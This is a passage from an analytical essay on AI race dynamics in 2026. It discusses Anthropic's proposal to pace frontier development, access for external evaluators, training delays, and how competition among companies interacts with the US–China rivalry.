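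Anthropic went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators such as METR access similar to its employees' to check whether it kept its commitments. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and then governments would coordinate with authoritarian states. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk endorsed the call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public.

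Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. According to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat, he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns. Two weeks later, Meta and five other companies signed the White House accord. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

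The companies thus agreed most readily to the measure that carried the least risk for them. A company that lets evaluators in loses little if its rivals don't follow, which is the "low exposure" factor of 2019. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, in order to protect their trade secrets.

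Anthropic's announcements of 30 November are harder for the prize model to explain. The company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). After training any model that advanced the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model to make later ones more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that this waiting period could grow over time. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

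In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. If dangerous models are six generations away, as he optimistically supposes, these waits would add only 84 days in total. The waits Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months.

The delay still doesn't fit the bleakest version of the prize model, in which nobody slows down alone. Anthropic may have delayed because it cares about more than winning, or because it was ahead and could give up part of its lead. The delay didn't obviously hurt it with investors. Its shares rose about 7% that morning, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds also had to buy them that day. Not every rival followed. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a website hostile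 to Amodei's plan, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But those releases came before the announcement, and they reveal little about how carefully Google trained the models.

Amodei offers another explanation of why caution might spread, which he calls a "race to the top". Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the 2013 model, precautions would then add to a team's capability as well as slowing it, and if the gain were large enough, the most careful team could win. The evidence for this effect is mainly Amodei's own account, and thezvi suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The effect should also be strongest for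 practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt, because few researchers will turn down a company over a training date they never knew about.

### How the two races feed each other

Ferguson describes two barely controlled AI races, one among about five companies and the other between the United States and China. He compares the companies to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*, fighting over a new market that no authority controls. He wants the two countries to agree on arms control and the companies to agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He argues that the companies would have less need to behave like gangsters if the two countries competed less fiercely.

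He is probably right that the race between states makes it harder to control the race between companies. In May Trump postponed an order on reviewing AI models, saying the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way. A political action committee that has raised more than $125 million, with support from OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, warns that AI rules would help China gain superiority. In August the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that an AI regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", Fortune reported. Amodei himself rules out a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Companies could escape their race if the government held them all to the same rules, but the government hesitates because nobody can impose those rules on China.

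The influence also runs the other way, because governments buy much of their AI from these companies. In 2025, as Amodei announced, the Department of War gave Anthropic a two-year, $200 million agreement to develop prototypes for national security. Ferguson cites a proposal by Shyam Sankar of Palantir that the armed forces should adopt new models within 30 days of their public release. If they did, a model that OpenAI rushed out to beat Google would be in military use within a month. Chinese officials could interpret such releases as a steady American arms build-up, even if the companies cared only about market share.

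But a truce between the governments would not end the companies' race. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, and this would be true even if China had no AI industry. A delay would also affect the two races differently. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A waiting period that bound every American company would leave their order much the same, but it could shrink their lead over China each time. If Chinese developers kept up their own pace, 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead in two generations of models, and 60-day waits would use up a twelve-month lead in six. The real loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would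 have less to copy.

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and they might help with both the race between companies and the race between countries. If METR's staff could confirm to Google that Anthropic had kept its 14-day wait, Google would have some reason to accept a similar limit. Washington might one day offer Beijing similar evidence about American companies. But the companies already limit evaluators' access to protect trade secrets from domestic competitors, and both governments would have much more to hide.
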